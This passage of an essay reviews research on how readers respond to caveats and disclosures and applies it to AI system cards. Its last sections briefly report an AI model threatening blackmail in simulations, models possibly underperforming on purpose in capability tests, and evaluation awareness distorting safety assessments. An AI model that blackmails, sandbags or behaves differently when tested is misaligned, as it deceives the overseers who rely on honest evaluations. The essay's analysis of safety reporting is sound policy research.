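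Theories of unravelling predict that readers will treat missing information as bad news. These participants did roughly the opposite, like the guessers who put too much trust in a player who hid a number. They had less reason to be suspicious than those guessers, because the texts named no source and nothing suggested that anyone had left out a grade. Schneider and colleagues think that readers who are used to seeing a label might treat a missing one as a warning sign. If every system card had to grade the evidence behind each conclusion, an ungraded conclusion would stand out.

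People also reacted about as strongly to the ambiguous label as to the "low" one. An ideal reader's reaction would usually fall between the reactions to "high" and "low". With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that many readers would react to a statement such as "evaluation awareness may have affected these results in either direction" as if it said the results were poor.

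Giving a reason for the label made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for writers of system cards, because expert readers need the reasons in order to adjust. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the words "low" and "high" may be so strong that they outweigh the explanation, or that a national death rate was too remote from people's own decisions for them to care. Regulators deciding about a particular model would presumably care more.

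### Checking what readers understood

Trust ratings have no right answer, so they can't show whether readers understood a developer's caveats. A reader who rates a developer four out of seven might have understood the caveats perfectly, misread them or skipped them. To test understanding, researchers have to ask questions with correct answers.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on ways of stating uncertainty, with 995 participants in the United States and Norway. Participants read a short summary of a trial that tested whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some summaries described the overall uncertainty in plain language, some in the standard phrases of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, and some not at all. Half of the summaries also gave a margin of error.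 Participants then chose one of four answers to say how sure they were about the effect. Given the evidence, the right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

| Share who answered correctly | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement of overall uncertainty | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| GRADE phrases | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
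| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

When no margin of error was given, plain language raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Norway. The Norwegian increase could be due to chance, but the two countries' combined results show a real improvement. Plain language also raised the share of Americans who recognised that not enough was known to be sure, from 67% to 89%. Most Norwegians recognised this whichever version they read.

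Adding a margin of error to the plain-language version undid much of the gain. More people answered "very unsure", which was too pessimistic. This is a rare measured case of caveats making readers too unsure, and it occurred when two accurate statements of uncertainty appeared together. The effect was borderline statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. It still suggests a risk for system cards, where a single result may carry caveats about sample size, elicitation, refusals and evaluation awareness, and readers have to work out how uncertain the result is overall.

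The correct reading was that glasses might slightly reduce the chance of infection but might also slightly increase it. About 27% of people who saw the margin of error chose that answer, compared with 2% of those who didn't. So a range that barely reduces trust may also inform only a minority of readers. Holst and colleagues found no good evidence that education or skill with numbers changed the results, though unlike some readers of system cards, none of the participants were specialists in the subject.

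Even with the best version, nearly half of the Norwegians and most of the Americans got the wrong answer, although the researchers had repeatedly revised these summaries after testing them on readers. A system card is far longer and more technical. To help readers reach the right level of confidence, its writers could at least state that level in ordinary words next to the conclusion. Of the caveats tested here, there is the best evidence that this kind improved calibration, because Holst and colleagues scored it against a correct answer. The "low quality" label also moved beliefs in the right direction, but nobody knows whether it moved them too far.

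Explaining why a measurement might not matter may help too. Holst and colleagues cite randomised trials in which simple explanations led people to use evidence better when choosing prescription drugs. Some of these explanations covered surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for what patients care about, as cholesterol does for heart attacks. The explanations described the limitation without directing people to a particular choice. OpenAI's protein test has the same weakness as a surrogate outcome, and a similarly short explanation could be: "This test uses a harmless protein. A model that does badly on it might still be able to help someone make a dangerous one."

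## Experiments with warnings and stated limits on AI systems

When an AI system makes many predictions, researchers can measure how often it is right. They can then tell people about its weaknesses and compare people's confidence in the system with its accuracy. Most experiments on stated uncertainty do not allow this comparison, because nobody knows exactly how much trust the message deserves.

### A skin-cancer detector with a known weakness

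Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, made this comparison with 418 British adults. Each participant looked at 15 images of skin marks, each with an AI system's estimate of how likely the mark was to be melanoma, a skin cancer. They also saw a score for how reliable the estimate was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a £1.50 bonus.

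The researchers gave five groups different introductions before the task. The fifth group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the system's prediction a lot, even though it showed the same skin.

| Introduction | Average trust | Average estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
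| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the weakness | 73 | 75 |

People who were warned of the weakness trusted the system about six points more than people who saw no examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one of each kind of example but no warning. That gap was only about two points, which could easily be chance, so the examples may explain as much of the six-point difference as the warning does. Participants seem to have noticed the warning, since the warned group scored higher on questions that checked whether they had.

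Participants may have been right to leave their ratings unchanged. Ventura and colleagues had told all of them the system's overall accuracy, which already includes its mistakes on ordinary images. The weakness would matter more to someone about to use the system on blurry phone photographs.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the system's accuracy on the 15 images that person had seen. The warned group differed from the no-examples group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. They had predicted that the warning would produce the best calibration and consider this partly confirmed, though they call the differences inconsistent. The warned group was not clearly better calibrated than the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning.

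Which of the five sets of images people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The set explained about 30% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of the system had the most influence. However, much of the 30% probably comes from the way calibration is calculated. If everyone rated the system at 70 regardless of what they saw, people would count as well calibrated if the system got 70% of their images right, but not if it got 50% right. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

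The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 images. That isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were correct.

### Warnings on a chatbot's answers

Chatbot companies routinely warn users that answers may be wrong. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), two experiments from 2024 suggested that such warnings can help. Metzger and colleagues reduced excessive trust by adding plain-language disclaimers about a model's limitations. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but", while a more impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well.

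Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word, with less certain words shaded a darker red.

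People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no warning. The two less detailed displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step of reasoning also used web searches and links less to check for themselves. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

The uncertainty scores may partly explain the result. The researchers deliberately used scores of ordinary quality, and models of this kind are often confident when they are wrong. Even an ideal reader can't gain much from a warning that doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

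The extra agreement with shaded answers is harder to explain, but people may have assumed the unshaded words were reliable. If so, a system card with detailed caveats on some results could make readers too confident in the others. The drop in checking suggests that an official might also treat a thorough limitations section as a substitute for asking an outside evaluator.

Other research on AI disclaimers has produced mixed results. The literature review in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and others in which they did not affect experienced users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which participants trusted a model more when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty.

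Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, makes the stronger claim that disclaimers can create overconfidence because people take them as signs of honesty. The evidence for this is weak. In the study, 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The position and prominence of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. The claim about overconfidence comes from answers to open-ended questions, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

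The main measure is also doubtful. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for people who saw one. Participants were apparently rating something else, perhaps their general caution. Todkar compared AI texts with financial and medical ones to judge whether AI disclaimers reduce trust, but this comparison can't separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of the subject.

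### When better understanding lowers trust

Showing people more clearly how a system works can also reveal its flaws, as a warning can. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw charts explaining why a biased model had approved or refused loans. In one test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The study measured how much participants trusted the model and used factual questions about each decision to measure how well they understood it.

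They then ran three experiments, each changing either the charts or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts state each factor's influence explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model replaces the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Charts make the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

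Clearer charts helped people understand the biased model, and they rightly trusted it less. People were also right to trust the fairer model more. But the third change raised trust too, although the model was as biased as before.

This experiment is better evidence than most that a fall in trust can be a sign of good communication. It doesn't show that understanding always lowers trust, since the flaw was real and people could recognise it as unfair once they saw it. A reader may need more background to see why a test on a harmless protein is a weak guide to weapons risk.

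People's interests had a much larger association with trust than the charts did. Participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them, trusted it more by 1.26 standard deviations, though the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. A company eager to use a new AI model may likewise find the safety report more convincing than it should.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they answered the questions was only 0.33. This makes it hard to interpret studies such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which 128 people rated charts with and without AI-written explanations. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01, but people may only have felt that they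 understood more.

### A short card against a full report

People who read about AI risks at work usually have to act on the information, such as by recommending a system or objecting to it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested how well two kinds of document prepare them to do this. One was a full impact assessment report, which organisations write to describe an AI system's risks and benefits. The other was a card that summarised the same content in tables and plain language.

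The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

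| | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails with the card, and wrote them faster. Members of the public who had the card scored higher on average than compliance experts who had the report. If professionals struggle to use a report they can read in a few minutes, they will probably get much less out of a 200-page system card.

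But the marks don't measure whether participants' beliefs were accurate. Participants could recommend or reject either system, and neither answer was wrong. To earn top marks, an email had to make a clear recommendation and draw on points such as risks, benefits, data and safeguards, which the card set out under separate headings. Someone could score 5 while badly overestimating how well the safeguards worked. Some participants, including a developer who suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", also distrusted the card's brevity.

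Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues on model cards, which are short standard documents describing a model's uses, performance and limits. Non-experts found longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Length may therefore make a system seem more trustworthy while making the document less informative. A developer that wants to reassure people would then have little reason to shorten its system card.

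Researchers are also trying to make evaluation results easier to read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that turns gaps in a model's test records into plain statements for regulators and the public, such as that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model. People who tried it in interviews mostly liked it, but that doesn't show that they would draw better conclusions from the results.

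### What the public expects from testing

How much a caveat needs to correct depends on what readers expected from testing in the first place.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 Americans without a background in computer science how far testing can eliminate flaws, stop hackers and "prevent people from being harmed" by an AI system, among other things. The five possible answers ran from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". Before participants read anything, each group's average was between 2.07 and 2.33. If the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 4, as seems likely, these averages are slightly above a moderate extent. If they scored them from 1 to 5, the averages are closer to "a small extent".

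The typical participant didn't see testing as a guarantee. Readers of a system card are therefore less likely than developers' critics might fear to conclude that a model is safe because it passed. The questions covered testing in general, though, and people may be more trusting of a specific result from a well-known company.

Participants then read several pages about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations, and a fifth read alarming texts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, confidence in testing averaged 1.85 in the fifth group and between 2.32 and 2.46 in the others. The questions before and after the reading differed, so the fifth group's fall from 2.17 to 1.85 may partly reflect harder questions. The gap of about half a point between the groups is better evidence, because everyone answered the same questions after the reading.

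One of the three alarming texts was Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Testing had found this problem, but readers may still have taken the finding as a reason to doubt testing. The experiment can't separate the effect of this text from that of the other two, but if readers do respond this way, a developer that reports a dangerous behaviour could reduce public confidence in the testing that found it.

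The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's views. Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that it makes no meaningful difference to confidence in testing. What a text said about AI mattered more than whether it used human terms.

### From one answer to a whole evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a trial that gave some readers a system card with its caveats and others the same card without them. The experiments with chatbots and skin images are the closest substitutes, but they tested warnings about an AI system's answers rather than caveats about evaluations of the system, like those in a system card.

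Some of the results should still carry over because they concern how people read, whether the warning is about a medical answer or a biology test. People can notice a warning without changing their judgment, and a display of uncertainty can lead them to check less. They can also trust a document more because it hides a flaw.

Other results depend on what readers can do about the warning. A chatbot user who doubts an answer can look it up, so even a vague warning is useful if it prompts a search. A vague caveat is less useful in a system card, because a reader who doubts a developer's biology test can't rerun it and has to decide from the caveat alone how much to discount the result.

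Warnings on individual answers are also much easier to check for accuracy than a safety report's conclusions. If a model gives 70% confidence for each of 1,000 answers, researchers can count how many are right. They can't do this for a developer's conclusion about whether a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon, because there is only one such conclusion.

A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes means that it may be less capable than it seems, while a caveat that a test may have missed a dangerous ability means that the model may be more capable than it seems. A reader used to chatbot disclaimers could see the word "limitations" in a system card, conclude that the AI isn't very good, and be reassured by a caveat that is a reason for concern. None of these experiments could have detected that mistake.

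## Trials with patients, doctors, peer reviewers and officials

Most volunteers in the laboratory experiments had a few dollars at stake and no special knowledge of what they were judging. Other researchers have tested disclosure on patients about to see their own doctors, scientists reviewing papers for a journal, and doctors assessing new drugs. These people often noticed a disclosure but did not act on it. In one well-known experiment, doctors did react, but they discounted good studies about as heavily as bad ones.

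### Patients who learn what their doctors earn

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 1,903 patients at a large American academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from the healthcare industry in the previous year. Some patients received an ordinary reminder letter. For others, the hospital added a disclosure of the doctor's financial ties, sometimes with an explanation of the risks of such ties, the benefits, or both.

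Patients who received a disclosure were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointments. Among the 867 patients who completed a survey afterwards, those who had received a disclosure knew more about their doctor's ties to industry but didn't trust the doctor or the hospital significantly less. Explaining the risks or benefits made no significant difference either.

Patients may have had good reason not to react. Someone who has seen the same doctor for years knows a lot about that doctor besides the payments, whereas the people who lost trust in a recorded doctor in the laboratory had only the recording to go on. A patient could also keep the appointment and go on trusting the doctor but still ask whether a cheaper drug would do, which measures of attendance and trust wouldn't detect. Rose and colleagues conclude that the letters educate patients but aren't a complete solution if the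 aim is for patients to allow for a doctor's possible bias in their decisions.

### Peer reviewers who thought they could correct for bias

Peer reviewers are more like the expert readers of a system card, since their job is to find weaknesses in someone else's evidence. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Some of each manuscript's reviewers got an email listing the conflicts of interest its authors had declared, or saying that they had declared none, and the rest got no such email. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and the editors didn't know about the trial.

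The table gives reviewers' average scores, from 1 to 5, for how desirable it would be to publish the paper.

| Papers | Reviewers without the disclosure | Reviewers with the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Authors declared a conflict | 2.85 | 2.96 |
| Authors declared company funding | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Authors declared no conflict | 2.62 | 2.62 |

Disclosure didn't lower the scores. The trial could easily have detected a change of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors typically said would alter their decision on a paper. For papers with a declared conflict, disclosure probably didn't lower the average score by more than about 0.05 points.

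Of the reviewers who received the email and answered a later survey, 78% remembered reading the information, so most hadn't simply missed it. Reviewers said conflicts of interest were important and strongly believed they could correct for a conflict they knew about. But when the researchers showed the disclosures to reviewers who hadn't seen them and asked what scores they would have given, the scores hardly changed. People's confidence that they can correct for bias is therefore poor evidence that they do. A survey asking officials whether they find the conflict-of-interest statements in system cards useful would have the same weakness.

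Some of this inaction may have been justified. The declared conflicts included grants from governments and universities, and even when authors had declared a conflict, reviewers mostly disagreed that it was "significant". A reviewer who thinks a conflict is trivial should ignore it. Company funding made no detectable difference either, although the trial wasn't designed to compare types of funder.

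John and colleagues also point out that reviewers had no guidance on whether to respond to a disclosure by recommending rejection, checking the methods more closely or asking for another expert's opinion. They suggest that editors could send papers with serious conflicts of interest to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, tells authors to report their conflicts of interest and any procedures they used to stop those conflicts from influencing the trial. Readers can check these procedures. For example, if a developer that ran its own tests reports that an outside group set the danger threshold before anyone saw the scores, an official knows that the developer couldn't have adjusted the threshold to suit the result.

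### Doctors who marked down company-funded trials

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found a stronger reaction in an experiment published in 2012. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, they gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of three invented trials, each testing an invented drug, such as "lampytinib" for high cholesterol. The researchers varied the trials' rigour (high, medium or low) and their funding. Some summaries named a large drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and some named no funder.

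The doctors recognised the differences in rigour. They also found a trial less credible, and were less willing to act on it, if the summary named a company as the funder than if it named no funder. The gap between company-funded and NIH-funded trials was larger. In *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012), a hospital press release carried by Medical Xpress, Kesselheim says that doctors marked down company-funded trials by similar amounts whether their quality was high or low. He worries that such distrust could keep good research from being used.

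Whether the doctors were wrong depends on what they were guarding against. The Incidental Economist notes that a reader can't easily tell whether a company withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or used a ghostwriter. If companies do these things as often with rigorous trials as with weak ones, it is right to discount both equally. But a rigorous design rules out some other ways of slanting a result, so doctors should probably discount rigorous trials somewhat less. Nobody knows exactly how large the discount should be in either case.

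Readers of safety reports face the same problem. Suppose a developer reports two reassuring results, one from a test it designed and scored alone and one from a test an outside group designed and ran. The developer could have suppressed other, less reassuring results in both cases, which is a reason to discount both. But it had far more opportunity to influence the first result, so an official who discounts them equally will put too little weight on the second. If most officials do this, developers have less reason to pay for better tests.

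Kesselheim's experiment probably exaggerates how strongly doctors react in ordinary reading. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. They also saw several summaries with different funders, which would have drawn attention to the funding. In two later experiments, doctors were not told the purpose and each read only one summary. Neither experiment found a clear effect.

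In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. They divided 354 French general practitioners into three groups. The first saw no mention of funding, the second saw the company's name, and the third also saw which authors worked for the company or had other ties to it. Doctors' confidence in the conclusions differed by no more than 0.6 points out of 10 between any two groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the researchers had planned to detect only a large effect, and their results are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points when doctors learned of both the funding and the authors' ties.

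In the second experiment, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug (*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*). The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when they read that a company had funded it and 4.76 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed, at 8.0 out of 10, that drug companies can influence study results. They apparently didn't apply this general belief to this trial.

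Readers in both groups may instead have already allowed for a conflict of interest. A psychiatrist who reads about a promising new drug may assume that a drug company paid for the trial, in which case the disclosure adds nothing. Similarly, a system card's admission that the developer ran its own tests adds nothing if readers already assume it. An experiment that compares readers with and without a disclosure can't show whether they ignored the conflict or had already allowed for it.

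The psychiatrists rated the trial as less credible when the new drug beat an established one (4.29) than when it did no better and had serious side effects (5.10). If experts read safety reports in the same way, they would be warier of a finding that favours the developer, such as a score below a danger threshold, even without a reminder of who ran the test.

### What payment registers did to prescribing

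These trials measured only how readers react. A disclosure rule can also affect the people whose interests it exposes. The best field evidence of this comes from public registers of drug companies' payments to doctors.

Massachusetts passed such a rule in 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors near the state's borders with doctors just across them. After the law took effect, Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions in all three drug classes studied: statins (which lower cholesterol), antidepressants and antipsychotics.

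Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin studied the same law using data on about 2,700 doctors at academic medical centres in Massachusetts and nearly 2,600 in four other states. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports their estimate that the law reduced prescriptions of marketed brand-name drugs by about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions. But the doctors who received the most from drug companies didn't change their prescribing significantly.

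The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a federal law, later extended disclosure to the whole country. In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, with three neighbouring states. They estimate that the federal law reduced new prescriptions of brand-name statins by 7%, and by 15% among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most before the law. *The Impact of Physician Payment Sunshine Act on Physician Prescribing Behavior* reports that in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, claims for brand-name drugs fell by 8% and spending on them by 13%.

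The timing suggests that readers of the register did little to cause the initial change. Companies had to start recording payments in August 2013, and the government first published them in 2014. Li and colleagues found the most prominent decline after recording began but before the register was published, when no patient could have looked up a doctor's payments in it. Doctors may have changed their habits because they expected embarrassment. Companies may also have marketed to them less, since *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024) found that drug companies spent significantly less on doctors' meals after the law.

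This matches the laboratory finding that many advisers refuse a conflict of interest when they would have to disclose it. It also means that a disclosure can be useful even if its readers, like the patients in Rose's trial, change nothing.

Whether patients benefited is less clear. Li and colleagues found little change in prescriptions of generic (cheaper, unbranded) statins. In Massachusetts, Medical Xpress (2017) reports that generic prescriptions also fell, though less sharply, which suggests that some patients may have gone without drugs they needed. Chao and Larkin also found no matching rise in generics, but they offer a more favorable explanation, that company meals had led doctors to prescribe drugs to people who would otherwise have received none. Prescription counts can't show which explanation is right.

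The registers also haven't stopped the payments. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the national register, lists $3.33 billion in general payments and $8.52 billion in research payments for 2024. The journalist Caroline Catherman puts the total for 2025 at $14.7 billion. She also describes a gap in the rules that lets payments to doctors go unreported if they come from a nonprofit that a company funds.

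A rule for AI developers might work similarly. If each company had to publish the number of days it gave outside testers, some would probably allow more days even before anyone read the figure. The Massachusetts results suggest that the companies with the most to gain from short tests would be the hardest to influence. Developers would also have more room to comply without saying anything definite, because they write the caveats about their own tests, whereas a register lists dollar amounts that drug companies report about doctors.

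### How officials use uncertain evidence

Officials have to decide what to do about an uncertain result, as well as whether to trust its source. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how policymakers and others working in international development respond to evaluations of aid programmes. Participants revised their beliefs more when results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that indicate how precise a result is. An official who read system cards this way would find a reassuring result from a handful of trials nearly as convincing as one from several hundred.

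Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that American officials' valuations of government programmes rose too little as the programmes' impact increased. Their valuations responded more to impact when they could compare programmes side by side. A developer could apply this by printing a new model's results beside those of its predecessor, with the number of trials and the margin of error for each.

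Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) report more encouraging results in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. They separate three things an analyst might mean by low confidence in a judgment: that the evidence is unreliable, that reasonable people disagree widely, or that new information could easily change the conclusion. In an experiment with national security professionals, all three affected how participants assessed a high-stakes decision, each in a different way. So people who work with uncertain reports can apparently use a caveat that specifies the kind of doubt.

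The third kind is especially useful to someone deciding whether to delay a release. Waiting has a clear benefit if another month of testing could easily change the developer's conclusion, but little if experts disagree for reasons that more testing wouldn't resolve, in which case an official may as well decide now. An official who reads only that "these results are uncertain" can't tell which situation applies.

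### Misreading evaluations and waiting for proof

Two works about AI policy argue that officials are likely to draw the wrong conclusions from evaluations, though neither measures how officials read them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht compares evaluation results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others see as a duck. A typical result is that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, while others focus on the conditions and object that the testers prompted it to misbehave.

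Leicht thinks both readings can be wrong. Worried readers may take an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities for a new danger, and sceptics forget that people outside the laboratory also prompt models to misbehave. The test conditions are a kind of caveat, so if Leicht is right, describing them honestly gives each side a reason to keep its view and makes it harder for the two to agree on a threshold for regulation.

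The experiments on vaccines and extreme weather only partly support this. If people react to stated uncertainty as the participants did, opposing camps should move closer in how much they trust a piece of evidence, but not necessarily in what they believe. They could therefore agree more about the quality of a test and still disagree about what to do.

Leicht also worries that officials are getting used to doing nothing when developers publish alarming results and release the model anyway. Either the results are as serious as they sound and the release is a scandal, or they only hint at what later models might do and the alarm is overblown. When no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm, and officials may then ignore a later warning that deserves attention.

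To prevent this, Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, from no release to release without limits. They should also state whether a result matters for the current model or only for where the technology is heading. This would give officials the guidance the peer reviewers lacked. Evaluators who depend on the developer for access might hesitate to recommend against a release, but Leicht would let someone else make the recommendation.

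In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about officials who wait for stronger evidence before regulating. They argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead, and they give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 explosion. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, at 95% confidence.

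A caveat can have opposite effects on officials, depending on what they want proved. An official who requires proof of safety will treat "our test may have missed a dangerous ability" as a reason to delay the model. One who requires proof of danger may take it as a sign that the science is immature and it is too early to regulate, and would then feel more justified in doing nothing even though the estimated risk had gone up.

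Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They consider the burden light, which is more plausible for a registration form than for a full outside assessment, although large developers have already promised to do some of this work.

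Some caveats may never reach an official, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing that an opponent could use in court. If companies have no duty to document risks, a careful company that lists its known weaknesses may therefore look worse than one that avoided writing them down.

Casper and colleagues write that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. They think a policymaker who knew this might interpret the article very differently. That is possible, but in John's trial, peer reviewers who were told about authors' conflicts of interest gave papers the same scores as reviewers who weren't.

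### What expert staff and hearings can correct

Officials seldom have to rely on reading a report once and alone. They have specialist staff, can question a company at a hearing, and deal with the same few developers for years, so they may later correct an error that one reader makes in an afternoon.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could tell a rigorous trial from a weak one, even from a short summary. In the hidden-number game, guessers improved with repeated feedback. John and colleagues suggest that journal editors, who handle many more papers than any reviewer, may use disclosures even if reviewers don't. Officials can also use a hearing to ask for what a report leaves out. If a committee asks how often a test caught models known to be dangerous, the developer must give a figure, admit that it never measured one or visibly decline to answer.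 When a system card omits the figure, readers can't tell whether the developer never measured it or chose not to share it.

Expertise alone didn't help the peer reviewers, who were experienced scientists with a duty to look for flaws. Staff would probably need a set procedure, such as sending any result that depends on a developer's own threshold to an outside specialist. Long dealings with a company also don't guarantee useful feedback, because a wrong negative result may never be discovered. Such dealings can bring back the social pressure that made people in the die experiments follow advice they distrusted. Cain and Banker argue that most bias in doctors is unintentional. If that is also true of company scientists, questioning them has limits too, because they could answer every question honestly and still be wrong.

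Caveats are most useful to expert staff when they contain specific information. A department needs only one statistician to calculate an upper limit on a model's true success rate from a count of failed attempts. If a developer writes only that its testing was limited, the statistician can't adjust for that much better than their colleagues can.

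## What AI developers' reports say about their own limits

Recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contain many caveats, some of them specific, but a hurried reader would miss most of them. A statistician can correct for a small test only if the developer published its size and the statistician finds it. The caveats also seldom change the reports' main conclusions.

### Where the caveats appear

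Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a four-page summary, followed by a five-page table of contents that shows where Anthropic put some of its caveats.

| Caveat | Page |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is somewhat uncertain whether the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons | 2 |
| A test of political influence campaigns was inconclusive | 3 |
| Anthropic ran most of the tests itself | 13 |
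| The automated audit of the model's behaviour may have blind spots | 106 |
| The assessment of the model's alignment may be unreliable in some ways | 127 |
| The model might have done badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills | 131 |

The summary doesn't mention evaluation awareness. Two months earlier, Anthropic's summary for a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, had reported that evaluation awareness was significantly higher than before, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A busy official who reads only the summary may therefore learn about the problem from one card but not the other. But an expert who goes straight to the chapter on the automated audit, which starts on page 104, will reach the discussion of blind spots two pages later.

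Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from several models together and connects its caveats more closely to its conclusions. Its limitations section, on pages 67 and 68, comes just before the overall risk assessment on page 71. One of the four limitations is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

The *Risk Report* presents its argument as numbered claims, most with a stated likelihood, so readers can work out which claims a limitation weakens. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have an unnoticed, severe and pervasive tendency to act against people's intentions. One of its four reasons is its alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness could distort. Another is its experience with training processes it deliberately made adversarial, which evaluation awareness in the released models affects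 less directly. A reader worried about evaluation awareness should therefore be less confident in the claim but not reject it.

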